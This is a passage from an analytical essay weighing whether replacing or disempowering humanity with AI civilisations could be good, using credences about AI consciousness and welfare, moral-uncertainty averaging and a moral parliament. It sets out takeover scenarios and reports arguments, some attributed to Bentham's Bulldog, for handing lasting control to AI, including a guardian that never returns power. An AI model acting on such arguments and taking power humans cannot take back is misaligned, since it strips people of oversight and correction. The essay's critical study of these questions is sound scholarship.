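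People's credences also depend on their theory of consciousness. Barnett argues in *A reflection on the posts I have written* that functionalists, who think a state is conscious because of what it does, not what it is made of, can hardly be confident that very sophisticated AI systems would feel nothing. A functionalist might put $c$ at 90%, which gives a value of 135 if $g$ is 75%. Someone who agrees with Anil Seth that consciousness may require a living body might put $c$ at 5%. The replacement would then be worth only 13.5 even if $g$ were 95%, a clear catastrophe.

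Experts disagree about $g$ too. Caviola and Saad asked them about the overall welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one appears. The average answer was 4.4 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is strongly positive, and 20% of respondents expected overall welfare to be negative. Optimists thought developers might design systems to be happy, or that systems could modify themselves to avoid suffering. Pessimists expected developers to train for usefulness and neglect welfare. These answers concern systems living alongside humans, so they are only a rough guide to a civilisation that has replaced us.

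Researchers may find it easier to make progress on $g$ than on $c$. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) suggests that they can assess whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, without first establishing that it is. Raising $c$ on weak evidence is also risky. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Seth worries that falsely attributing consciousness to AI would hamper efforts to control it. A mistaken belief that AI systems are conscious could therefore make case B both look better and become more likely.

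The size of the stakes can matter more than either credence. If the AI civilisation were a thousand times larger, its value would be 300,000 or −300,000. With $g$ at 75%, the replacement would beat the human future as long as $c$ was above 0.07%. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that a computer emulation of a whole human brain has interests as important as an ordinary person's. Other AI systems are less like us, but hardly anyone could be confident that their chance was below 0.07%. A utilitarian using these numbers would have to accept human extinction because of a probability that nobody can estimate reliably.

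### Allowing for moral uncertainty

The credences $c$ and $g$ are about facts, but people may also be unsure which facts matter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates these doubts. Someone may be sure that wellbeing requires consciousness but unsure whether an AI is conscious. Someone else, such as a preference utilitarian, may doubt that wellbeing requires consciousness at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, and assume that unconscious systems could then live as well or as badly as conscious ones. The value of the replacement rises only from 75 to 82.5 when $c$ is 50% and $g$ is 75%.

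Doubts about which moral view is right can make a larger difference. One way to handle them is to average the verdicts of different views, weighted by how likely each is to be right. In case B as first described, where the AI is conscious and thriving, the total utilitarian counts a gain of 200 over the human future. The other scores are invented.

| Moral view | Credence | Score for case B compared with the human future |
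| --- | --- | --- |
| Total utilitarianism | 40% | +200 |
| Concern for people now alive | 35% | −100 |
| Non-domination | 25% | −50 |

The average is 80 − 35 − 12.5 = +32.5, so the replacement looks good even though we give 60% credence to views that oppose it. But we have no common unit for comparing a good life for an AI with domination of a human. Doubling both negative scores would be just as defensible, and would make the average −15. If we kept the original negative scores but admitted that we don't know whether the AI systems are conscious or happy, the utilitarian gain of 200 would become a loss of 25 and the average would be −57.5.

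Averaging works better for questions of fact. Shiller and colleagues weighted the 13 perspectives in their consciousness model by how plausible experts find each one. They averaged probabilities, which share a scale, so the average has a clear meaning.

Another method is a "moral parliament", in which each view gets seats in proportion to its credence and imaginary delegates vote and bargain. With the credences above, case B would lose by 60 votes to 40. The utilitarians could then offer a deal in which humans keep a secure share of resources and AI systems build their civilisation elsewhere. They would give up very little, since a 1% human share would reduce the value of the AI civilisation from 300 to about 297. The other delegates would still want humans to consent and to hold enough power to protect their share.

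Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which humans control the solar system and AI systems decide what to do with the rest. He would also have AI systems use such a parliament if there turn out to be no objective moral truths. In his example, half the seats go to total utilitarians and 30% to people who hold that only effects on particular people matter. The remaining 20% go to people who think an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above a certain level. This last group might oppose even a happy AI civilisation. If the level were 5 and each AI had a wellbeing of 3, every additional AI would make the world worse by 2. The three groups disagree about which lives to create, but none represents people who care about domination or consent, so the choice of delegates already settles part of the question.

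Moral uncertainty is also a reason to avoid an irreversible choice. Bentham's Bulldog replies that humans can lock in bad institutions too, and that power held by AI might later pass back to humans. That reply is fair if the AI would return power when asked, but in case B no humans are left to receive it, and in case C the guardian never gives it up.

### Common mistakes

Some people mistake capability for value, citing the output and discoveries of an AI-run world as evidence that it is going well. A test for this mistake is to keep growth the same and change the AI's goal or whether anyone is conscious. Cases A and B could have identical output, so anyone who gives them the same verdict for that reason is making the mistake.

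People who treat every delegation as permanent react to case D as if it were case C. They often cite the proportion of decisions that AI makes, but that could be 90% in both cases. The cases differ in who could take the decisions back, how quickly, and whether they would need the AI's help. The opposite mistake is to call a handover reversible because the law permits reversal, without checking whether people could still run the hospitals and power stations after reversing it.

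Another easy mistake is to compare AI with an idealised human future. In the numerical example for case C, the human future is worth 100 on average, but 910 if everything goes well. Someone who compares a replacement worth 75 with the 910 will see a loss of more than 90%, when the expected loss is 25%. People who make this mistake usually describe a human future with no wars, dictators or factory farms.

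Supporters of AI rule can make the same mistake in reverse. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether we would rather have important decisions made by a very wise superintelligence or by a random president who consults one. He also guesses that the future without a handover would have less than 1% of the value of the best possible world, and he compares that future with a handover "done correctly". A fair comparison would include botched handovers as well as bad presidents.

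Finally, people can judge a case by whether the word "disempowerment" applies to it. Case C disempowers humans, and some people would say that case D does too, since AI makes most of the decisions. Bentham's Bulldog even says that the best future for humanity involves our being disempowered "in some sense". An argument that depends on the word will stop being convincing when we replace it with a description of what people can no longer do. For example, "Disempowerment is a catastrophe, and this is disempowerment" sounds convincing, but clearly needs a further argument once we describe the case as "People can't overrule the AI on where to build power stations, but can dismiss it next year".

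Reassuring terms can mislead in the same way. According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's former institute sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to all intelligent life from Earth, including AI, and "hx-risk" for threats to humans. With those definitions, someone could accurately report that case B involves almost no x-risk, and a listener might not realise that all the humans die.
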